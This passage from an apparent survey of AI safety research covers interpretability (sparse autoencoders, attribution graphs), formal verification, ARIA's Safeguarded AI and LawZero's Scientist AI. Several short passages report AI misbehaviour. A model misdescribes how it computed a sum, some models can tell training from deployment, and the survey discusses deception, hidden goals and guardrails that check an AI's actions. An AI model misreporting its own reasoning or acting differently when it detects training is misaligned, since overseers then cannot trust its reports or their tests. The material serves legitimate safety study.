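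With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The trained network has a much wider margin because it uses five circles at once, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart instead of one. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2. Because 113 is prime, no wrong answer gets a perfect score on any of the circles.

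### How the researchers checked

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. They first broke the network's numbers down into waves of different frequencies, much as a sound can be separated into pitches. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong in the part of the network that encodes the inputs, and only five of those were significant in later parts.

They then looked for the multiplication. The formula for cos(x + y) combines two products in equal amounts with opposite signs. The researchers measured amounts of 44.6 and −43.6 in the part of the network that handles the first of the five circles. Across all five circles, the predicted cosines and sines accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the signals the researchers examined. The full scoring formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's final scores.

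Most individual neurons fitted the account as well. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. When the researchers replaced the outputs of those 433 neurons with the formula's values, the network's error rose by 3 per cent, but it got just as many sums right.

Finally, they removed each of the five frequencies in turn from the final scores, and each removal made the error much larger. Removing everything except those five frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent. When they deleted the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five cosines and five sines, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.73 expected from random guessing.

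This explanation is very thorough. It predicts what happens when someone changes the network, and the researchers could check it on every input the network can receive. It doesn't explain everything, including the 79 neurons that did not fit well. The analysis also took what the researchers called "significant amounts of manual effort", even though the network had only one layer and one task.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circuit was already forming, but outside tests missed it because the network's performance on new sums hardly changed. Builders who could watch a dangerous ability develop like this would have a warning before it showed in behaviour. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to watch because they had already studied the finished network, and they could not predict when the jump in performance would come.

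The explanation may also fail for another network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes other researchers' finding that a network trained on modular addition could learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", or even run several algorithms in parallel.

### More features than neurons

Most neurons in the adding network dealt with one frequency each, but neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells a researcher very little about the input.

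Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen. If a network has more features than neurons, it can represent each feature as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and let the directions overlap. They called this superposition, and demonstrated it with networks that had to squeeze a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) writes the same model in two short equations:

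h = Wx

y = [Wᵀh + b]₊

The list x holds the strength of each feature. The table of weights W compresses x into a shorter list h, and the same table with its rows and columns swapped (Wᵀ) expands h again. The network then adds adjustable numbers b and replaces any negative results with zero, as the small plus sign indicates. Training makes the output y as close to x as possible.

Elhage and colleagues gave such a network five features and room for two numbers. When the features were usually present together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

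The pentagon works as long as features rarely occur together. Suppose its five directions have length 1 and are 72° apart, and only the first feature is present, with strength 1. When the network reads each direction, the first gives 1, its two neighbours give 0.31 and the other two give −0.81. If b is −0.31 for every feature, the false readings all become zero and only the first feature remains, at 0.69. (Longer directions would bring it back to 1.) Suppose instead that the first and third features are present together. They partly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while the second, which is absent, picks up 0.31 from each and reads 0.62. After the same correction, the output contains the second feature but neither of the two that are present.

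The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large model could store many times more features than it has neurons and seldom confuse them. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". But if real networks do store features this way, researchers who study neurons one at a time are looking at the wrong units.

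### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. Its first layer takes the activity of the model's neurons and turns it into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its second layer tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. Training minimises this quantity:

L = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖ ]

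The first term is the reconstruction error, where x is the model's activity and x̂ is the reconstruction. Feature i has strength fᵢ(x) and direction dᵢ. The second term adds a penalty for every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to use as few features as possible for each piece of text. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and E means the average over many examples. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version, and the earlier work used a similar one.

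Bricken and colleagues began with a one-layer language model that had 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activity and studied 4,096 features from one of them in detail. These included features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach around the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

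To see how much the features explained, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The features preserved 79 per cent of what the neurons contributed to the model's predictions. With 131,072 features and a lighter penalty, they preserved 94.5 per cent. The researchers advised taking these figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expected each further gain to need more features than the last, and some of the features were not cleanly interpretable.

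One of the researchers scored 412 ranges of activity from 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. On his scale, anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron represented. The team then had Anthropic's Claude write explanations for many more features and tested whether the explanations predicted which tokens each one made more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

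An autoencoder might find patterns that are in the text but have nothing to do with what the model learned. As a control, the researchers scrambled the model's weights and repeated the procedure. Most of the features that made sense were now single tokens, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the others, so the richer features depended on training.

It is harder to tell when such a list is complete. The autoencoder had one feature for base64 when it had 512 features in total, three when it had 4,096, and many more when it had 16,384. Bricken and colleagues suspected that an ideal set of features underlay these lists, but took no firm position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

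### A production model

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity from the middle of the model. They found features for famous people, places and security flaws in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures. Some were about lying or seeking power. The researchers warned against reading much into these, since a model needs a concept of lying to understand a novel, and having one doesn't mean it will lie.

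Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity at the one place the researchers looked. The 65 per cent is not comparable with the earlier 79 per cent, which measured the effect on predictions.

In the largest autoencoder, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 12 million features were left. Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in this model, a figure that seems to include the dead ones. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 12 million would be about 1 per cent.

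The team relied heavily on AI for the checking. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 examples for each of four features, which the team had picked because they were easy to describe, and the researchers looked over some of the ratings. No one could inspect millions of features by hand, so people already have to trust one model they don't fully understand to help them study another.

### From features to attribution graphs

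To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know how its features affect one another, as well as what the features are. *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method for this, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller production models. For a single prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features with arrows that show how strongly each contributes to later features and to the answer. They then removed the weak connections to make the graph readable.

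In this work, researchers found the circuit that gets from Dallas to Austin. They tested it by replacing the activity for "Texas" with activity for "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Amodei mentions other graphs that show the model choosing a rhyme before writing the line, and using the same concepts in different languages.

The model's method for ordinary addition is a good comparison with the small network's. For 36 + 59, one set of features estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the method the graph showed.

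Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs left out much of the computation and did not show what determines which earlier words the model draws on. Each graph took a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. If a model contained just a million circuits and each took two hours to find, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years, which is why Anthropic is trying to automate the search.

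### A simpler method does better

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model really uses, they should help with practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including those unlike the training examples. The team, led by Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on modular addition, published disappointing results in March 2025.

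The competing method was a linear probe, a standard technique that requires very little computation. Researchers label examples as harmful or harmless, then find the weighted sum of the model's activity that best separates the two groups. The probe did almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors built from autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe also did worse when it received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the reconstruction had apparently lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

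The autoencoders had learned mostly from ordinary text, and the team found that training them on conversations closed about half of the gap. Better training might close more. But the features were supposed to be the model's own concepts, and harmful intent is not an obscure concept.

A stronger reply is that a probe can only look for something people have thought of and can label. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes this kind of monitoring as a "less ambitious alternative" to understanding how a model thinks, because it searches for concepts that people specify beforehand. A probe for harmful requests won't reveal that a model has acquired some other bad habit, but an autoencoder might, since nobody has to specify what it should find. The same document warns that probes may also fail when real misbehaviour differs from the artificial examples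 used to train them.

The DeepMind result is good evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known problem when labelled examples are available. It is weaker evidence about the search for unknown problems, which has no such simple baseline. But the lack of a baseline also makes success harder to demonstrate, which has led some researchers to argue that interpretability should aim at useful tools and give up on complete explanations.

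### Amodei's target for 2027

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He wants the equivalent of a hospital scanner, which developers would use to check a model for many kinds of problem, including deception and weaknesses that let users get round its safeguards. They would try to fix what they found with further training, then scan again to see whether it had worked. In 2025 he was ready to "bet strongly" that such a scanner would work reliably, even on very advanced AI, within five to ten years.

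That means between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they worked. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 is therefore earlier than the date he was confident about, though it may also require less. The closest he came to proposing a gate was to suggest that, if export controls gave democratic countries a lead of a year or two over China, those countries might use some of that time for interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI.

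Progress towards the goal is hard to measure because Amodei did not say which problems count or how often a scan would have to find them. Judging whether a scan finds "most model problems" also requires some idea of how many there are. In Hubinger's terms, the goal requires at least a large part of level 4, since someone has to search the whole model. If the problems include deception, it requires level 7. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku is mostly at level 1 and covers only part of each model.

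Those models date from 2024. The ones that need scanning now are much more capable and, according to Hubinger, harder to audit. Amodei does not see the race as all or nothing, and a scanner that found a quarter of a model's problems would be well worth having. But it would miss the rest, so developers would still need some other reason to trust the model.

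## Specifying what a system may do and proving that it complies

Supporters of formal verification want a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification. With such a proof, builders could predict that the system would stay within its limits even in situations nobody had tested, though they might still be unable to explain how it reached any of its decisions. Supporters think such a proof is enough, and that it may be easier to achieve than a full account of how a network works internally.

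### Scaffolding

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed an early staged version of this idea and compared it to the way ancient builders made stone arches. An arch is unstable until it is finished, so they laid the stones on a wooden form and removed the form at the end. Developers would likewise begin with an AI system so limited that they could prove it safe. They would use it to help build a second, less limited system and to construct a proof that the second is safe. The second would help with the third, and so on. The early systems would also model human values and forms of government, because later specifications would need those models.

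The test for moving from one stage to the next is unusually clear, since a proof is either valid or it isn't, and Conjecture's roadmap had nothing as definite. But someone has to choose what to prove, and a mistake in that choice could pass from one stage to the next even if every proof is valid. Omohundro also saw that people would need protection from dangerous systems that others might build. He thought that finding these systems might require pervasive surveillance, and hoped that AI could limit the surveillance to precisely defined dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private.

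Ten years later he and the physicist Max Tegmark adapted the plan to neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a blog post about their paper, sets out the steps. Developers first write trustworthy AI systems that can search for proofs and check them, and people specify the safety properties they want. Developers then train increasingly powerful networks, use mechanistic interpretability to translate what the networks have learned into ordinary software, and have the proof-searching systems prove that this software has the properties. Stephen Downes, in a summary on his website, quotes the paper's advice to start with easier problems, such as provable cybersecurity, before trying to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

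People can use proofs from an AI system they don't trust, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works, even if the person who suggested those numbers is dishonest. A program that checks proofs can be a few hundred lines long, so people can read all of it even if they can't follow the proofs themselves.

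A proof about software also holds only if the hardware works. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with its own proof based on physics, and combine them into larger systems. A commenter defending the plan under *Provably Safe AI* calls the goal "an absolute foundation of trust". If someone tampered with a device, it would erase its secret keys. Developers could also build AI chips that work only in one location or for a limited time.

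### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brings this and several similar proposals into one framework, called guaranteed safe AI, which has three components. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's co-authors. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can audit.

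Suppose a laboratory uses an AI system to decide which customers' orders for DNA to fill. The specification might forbid any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the verifier would calculate an upper limit on the chance that the system accepts a forbidden order. Translating a program from C to Rust is an easier case. The specification requires that the new program do what the old one did and lack certain security flaws, and the world model only has to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

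The AI system can remain a black box, as long as the verifier approves what it does. Dalrymple and colleagues use chess to explain why checking a system's actions might be easier than understanding the system. The rules of chess are much simpler than the knowledge of a good player, and anyone who knows the rules can check that a grandmaster's move is legal. Similarly, people may be able to write an understandable model of the world in which an AI system acts long before they can understand how it chooses its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between fields.

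They prefer a model to testing because test results only apply to conditions like those tested. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a driver intervening, its failure rate on those roads is probably low. But once people are used to such cars, they may start driving more aggressively around them, and that estimate would no longer apply. Their other example is bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

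### Levels of assurance

Each component can be weak or strong, and the framework grades all three. A higher number means more safety if the approach succeeds.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No numerical guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
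| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, which developers compare with some that people wrote | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that use learned versions of human concepts | Automated attempts to make the system fail, from outside |
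| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | The same, but also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Comprehensive hand-written rules | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked at any time |
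| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At level 7, developers know that the search would eventually find every failure. The important addition at level 8 is that they also know how much is left to find if they stop the search after a month. Nearly all the testing that AI companies do before a release falls within levels 1 to 5.

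The paper isn't entirely strict about this. Its formal definition also admits guarantees that hold only as computing time grows without limit. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), published by ARIA, the British research agency that employed Dalrymple, accepted levels 7 to 9 for the agency's programme. The colour-coded scales for world models and specifications also have a middle group, for approaches that may qualify depending on the details. A system can also combine levels. Engineers might model a car's sensors rigorously and the pedestrians around it much more loosely, and the guarantee for the whole journey would depend on both models.

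### One in a million becomes one in a hundred

Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, according to the world model. The people who wrote the model think there is a one in a hundred chance that it is wrong in a way that matters. If it is wrong, the proof says nothing about what will happen, so a cautious calculation assumes a violation:

P(violation) ≤ (0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 1) ≈ 0.010001

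The overall guarantee is that the risk is at most about one in a hundred. That limit would barely change if mathematicians made the proof a thousand times stronger, so that the risk under the model was one in a billion instead of one in a million. If scientists improved the model until its chance of being wrong fell from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, the overall risk would fall almost tenfold. The proof can't establish the model's chance of being wrong. Someone has to estimate it from experience and judgement, and people are often overconfident about their own models.

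Errors also accumulate with time, as they do in Conjecture's chains of almost perfect steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Here n is the number of steps. If ε is one in ten thousand, the guarantee falls to 37 per cent after 10,000 steps. This is a reason to let a system run for a short period and verify it again before it continues. Another recommendation in the framework is to monitor the world for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system if they appear. A car can't safely turn off its controller on a motorway, for example, so its backup has to be able to bring it to a safe stop.

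### What the model leaves out

Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough in the cases that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. Even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough. Proving that a molecule is harmless to people, for example, would also require knowing a great deal about the human cells it will encounter. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point and would infer such facts from data, allowing generously for uncertainty.

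They answer the broader objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This is an advantage, although an explicit assumption can still be false. They also make a weaker argument, that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

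The AI system's model of the world might be as opaque as the rest of the system. A proof of safety also has to cover every way of doing harm, while a system that is trying to do harm needs to understand only one.

People are especially hard to model. Under the framework, a model could list a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. For example, a car would have to be safe whether a pedestrian stops, walks or runs. Choosing the range is difficult. If it includes people who leap in front of the car at the last moment, the verifier will hardly ever let the car move, and if it leaves them out, the proof doesn't cover them.

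Specifications have a similar problem. Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, so the company needs a very detailed world model. It could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but then someone has to find out what the chatbot believes, which is again an interpretability problem. The company could also specify something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system that optimises for the measure may find harmful advice that the measure misses.

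The authors point out that other approaches to AI safety also need a precise statement of what the system should do, and they expect AI to help people write and criticise such statements. Narrow tasks avoid most of the difficulty. For example, proving that no one can log in to a computer without the right password requires no definition of harm. The approach is therefore strongest where the system's job is limited and its surroundings are mostly software, and weakest for the open-ended systems that people worry about most.

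### Turning a network into a program

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan includes the more ambitious step of replacing the network with code. Michaud and colleagues (2024) automated this for small networks in *Opening the AI black box*. These networks read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers from each step to the next as memory. The method simplifies that list into a few whole numbers, records how they change with each input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the changes. It then writes the result as a Python program.

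Adding binary numbers is a simple illustration. A network can work from right to left and take one digit from each number at a time, so all it has to remember is whether to carry a one. The memory might be spread across dozens of numbers inside the network. But if those numbers always end up close to one of two patterns, the method can call one pattern 0 and the other 1. With a and b for the two digits and c for the carry, there are only eight cases, and two rules cover them all:

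digit = remainder of (a + b + c) ÷ 2

new carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, otherwise 0

A mathematician can prove that these rules add numbers of any length correctly, which no amount of testing could show about the network. The developers would then use the program and discard the network. It wouldn't matter if the two disagreed on some inputs, because the proof is about the program.

Michaud and colleagues tried the method on 62 similar tasks. It solved 32 and GPT-4 solved 30. The new method solved 13 that GPT-4 did not, so together they solved 43. GPT-4 learned to write programs from existing ones, but the new method needed no human-written code, which suggests that it could recover algorithms nobody has thought of.

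But these tasks have short, exact solutions, and it is unclear whether most of what a language model has learned could be written as a program of manageable length. A translation into ten million lines of code might be no easier to verify than the network. Researchers can also write compact proofs about a network without translating it, but so far they have done this only for small networks. If a large model contains a few exact procedures among much that is vague, researchers might be able to extract just those procedures.

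### Safeguarded AI changes direction

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that may well fail but would matter greatly if it worked. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, one of the framework's two lead authors. Under the original plan, researchers would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use the tools, and other teams would try the results on problems such as balancing an energy network or planning clinical trials.

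ARIA's programme aimed to show that people could get economic value from powerful AI while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a specification. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA hoped this demonstration would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* scheduled the £18 million project from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA had planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but it cancelled the project shortly before applications closed and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple says that each leading model of the past 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies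 would soon produce many of the abilities he needed without his help, and that the programme would probably not have selected any team.

The applications changed as well. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity. It had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that this was false. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Ammann says the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by protecting software from AI-assisted attacks.

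Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because formal verification has already worked there. A programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, showed that formally verified components, such as an operating-system core called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But proofs have historically taken disproportionately more effort to write as systems get larger. ARIA hopes that large numbers of AI agents can do this work. Its researchers are designing a proof database in which every entry must pass a check, so that agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other. People would concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes could still get through.

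Ammann lists as an open question how far AI can help, partly because that depends on how reliable and aligned the agents are. A checker will reject an invalid proof, but an agent could still propose a specification that leaves out something important. By early December 2026, ARIA was taking applications for verified security software on a rolling basis. Teams would work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group would attack what they built. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the previous call, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

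The new programme is probably more useful in the short term, but it is less of a plan for controlling superintelligence, because most of it concerns whether software and other things that AI helps to make are correct. A verified firewall would protect a power station from an AI attacker even if nobody understood the attacker, but it would not make anyone wait before training a stronger AI.

### Scientist AI

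Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the framework, is working on a different part of the problem through his nonprofit, LawZero, which describes its research as "a multi-step pathway to safe advanced AI". The first step is Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions but has no goals. People would use it to check the actions of other AI systems and to speed up research. Bengio proposes later using it to investigate whether superintelligence can be built safely, and if so, how.

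Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The design centres on the Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true, such as "this drug will damage the liver".

Training on human text could give such a system human motives, because a network that learns to continue what people write also learns to write like people who flatter, lie or want to survive. Bengio's group would therefore label the training data so that, if a website claims that a drug is safe, the data records that the website made the claim. "The drug is safe" would be a separate statement whose truth is unknown, and the Predictor would estimate its probability from all the evidence. The Predictor could then learn that companies often exaggerate, without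 learning to exaggerate itself.

The training must also give the Predictor no reason to influence events. Suppose a widely trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail. Customers respond by withdrawing their money, and the bank fails as predicted. If developers rewarded the system for this correct forecast, they would be training it to make the world easier to predict. LawZero would train the Predictor on a fixed set of data and never choose between versions based on the effects of their answers. Developers could add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as further evidence for the Predictor to explain.

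Any action would go through separate code with a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The guardrail would ask the Predictor for the probability of some harm H, such as a serious power cut, with and without the action, and compare them on a logarithmic scale:

Δ = logit P(H | act) − logit P(H | don't act), where logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

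If the patch raised the chance of a power cut from 1 to 2 per cent, Δ would be about 0.70, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block the patch. This assumes that doing nothing is safer, which might be false if attackers were already exploiting the flaw that the patch repairs.

### LawZero's safety argument

In July 2026, LawZero published a theorem about the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the best estimate that the data allow. The theorem then gives this bound:

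P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Training can multiply this share by at most C. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The theorem doesn't supply either number, so the case depends on the arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many wrong judgements that fit together. The Predictor would have to rate a series of dangerous steps as safe, perhaps over many conversations, while being accurate enough elsewhere to stay in its band. Few random Predictors would do that. Training should not make such Predictors much more common, since it never rewards an answer for its consequences.

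One worry is that a single hidden goal could produce all the wrong judgements at once. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would have to appear as a coordinated pattern of errors, and that training does not directly favour it. This is plausible but hard to check. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody can collect a sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also admit that their requirement on training is difficult to certify by observing a system from outside, and that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words.

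LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. Safety also depends on what the data show, so a Predictor could honestly approve an action whose danger nobody had recorded. The example of the world model that is wrong one time in a hundred applies here too.

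The organisation has proposed experiments to test the assumptions, but the announcement reports no results from them. A separate LawZero study tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered perfectly. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one that developers have applied during training and one that they sometimes apply when a model is in use. A model might therefore be able to notice when it is in training. This is a reason to distrust tests of behaviour, but not evidence that Scientist AI would work.

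Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports objections that the design may be less sound in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. Bengio thinks the design need not cost more than current methods, and says he has extended it to produce capable agents, which most customers want. His group still has to build an essential part. The July paper sets out what the labelling of the training data has to achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it.

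## Finding the theory first

LawZero's bound on the danger of a trained Predictor contains two numbers that nobody can calculate, because there is no theory of what training is likely to produce. Some researchers think no engineering plan will work until someone fills gaps like this, so they want to answer the basic questions first. One group studies agents and asks what it means for a system to reason, pursue a goal or have a concept. Another studies learning and asks why training produces one network rather than another.

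### Why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, argued for years that AI builders needed a theory of agents. In 2018 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue set in a world where people want to reach the Moon but have not discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. A researcher called Beth says that people who can't explain why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun won't be able to aim a rocket. She is working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares the institute's own research to solving that cannonball problem for a perfectly spherical Earth with no air.

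A one-line calculation from Newton's laws shows that, to orbit the Earth, a cannonball fired horizontally must leave at √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. This is about 7.9 kilometres a second. Gunners whose cannonballs travel a few hundred metres a second could practise for centuries without suspecting that a faster ball could orbit.

MIRI called this kind of work "deconfusion". In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) defines it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this, but thanks to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, an ordinary student can now see why the subtraction isn't allowed.

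Soares argues that people can build a powerful optimiser without understanding optimisation, since evolution did. Evolution selected for genes that spread, and produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Training a large system to achieve a goal might likewise produce a system that pursues something else. He also thinks researchers can't yet state the problem precisely. Nobody worries that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, will take over the world, however much computing power it has, because it reasons only about a Go board. A dangerous system would reason about the real world, but it is hard to say what that means. A hunter-gatherer who thinks spirits fill the forest is still reasoning about the real world, while a chess program isn't.

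The dialogue explains MIRI's view well, but it doesn't show that AI resembles a Moon landing. *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, written by someone then at Conjecture, accepts that Newton's mechanics would be useful but points out that it would not be enough. Many of the other problems were at least as difficult, and the engineers solving them learned a lot from rockets that blew up.

### Five dollars or ten

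Textbook theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, receives information from the screen and acts through the controller. An AI system, however, is part of the world it acts on. It has no sharp boundary separating it from its surroundings, is much smaller than they are, may have to reason about itself, and may have parts that work against one another. MIRI called the resulting problems "embedded agency".

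In one of them, a program must take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. It can read its own code. It searches for a proof of how much money each choice would yield, then makes the choice with the larger amount. Let S be this statement: "If I take the five, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing."

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
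2. It then gets 5 dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if the program finds a proof of S, S is true. The program can work this out from its own code.

By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, if a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, and a program that finds it before any other proof will take the five, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

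The program lacks a good account of what would happen if it did something its code rules out. Its designers could make it sometimes choose at random, so that it can never prove it won't take the ten. That works here, but an action may have different results when an agent takes it at random. For example, a shop that cuts its prices on randomly chosen days won't learn how its rivals would respond to a permanent cut.

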